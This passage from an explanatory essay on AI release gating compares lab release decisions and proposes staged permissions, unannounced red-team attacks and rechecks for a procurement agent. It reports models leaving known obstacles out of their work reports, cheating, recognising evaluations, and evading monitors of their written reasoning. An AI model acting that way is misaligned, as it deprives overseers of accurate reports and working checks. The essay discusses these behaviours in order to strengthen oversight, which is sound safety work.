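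The OpenAI and Anthropic cases do not show how much commercial pressure affects release decisions. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome. Anthropic released Fable 5 while preparing for a possible stock market listing, but the timing alone does not show that the listing influenced the decision.

GPT-6.2 Astra's release is harder to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better at reporting than GPT-6.1 Astra, and it later had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker. But without comparable scores and a fixed threshold,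 outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved enough or OpenAI accepted a lower standard.

A company can make its gates harder to weaken by letting anyone tighten a condition immediately but requiring a month's delay and the risk owner's signature to loosen one. Independent reviewers also help, though their independence can erode. Leveson and Thomas cite the independent technical authority that NASA set up after losing the space shuttle Columbia. US government auditors later found that this authority had deteriorated. The procurement company should therefore check from time to time whether its reviewer can still say no and has recently done so.

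Early stages without incidents can also mislead, because attackers may be waiting and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. According to the OpenAI document that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz infers that similar alignment scores mean developers are losing ground, because the tests are becoming less reliable. That is possible, but the scores may also be similar because the models behave similarly. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 is firmer evidence, because its pre-release tests missed severe misbehaviour that was discovered later.

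The company can reduce this problem by attacking its own agent at every stage, without warning the staff who monitor it, and by making the attacks more ambitious as the agent gains access. It can also phase in each new cap. When the agent reaches stage five, for example, its daily cap could be £4,000 for the first month instead of £10,000.

Even with these precautions, a period without apparent problems is not good evidence of security, and it can increase the danger. In the agencies' example, other agents came to trust the procurement agent while nothing seemed wrong, and nobody reviewed its permissions again. The company should therefore check at each gate which people and systems have begun to depend on the agent, and whether they still check its work.
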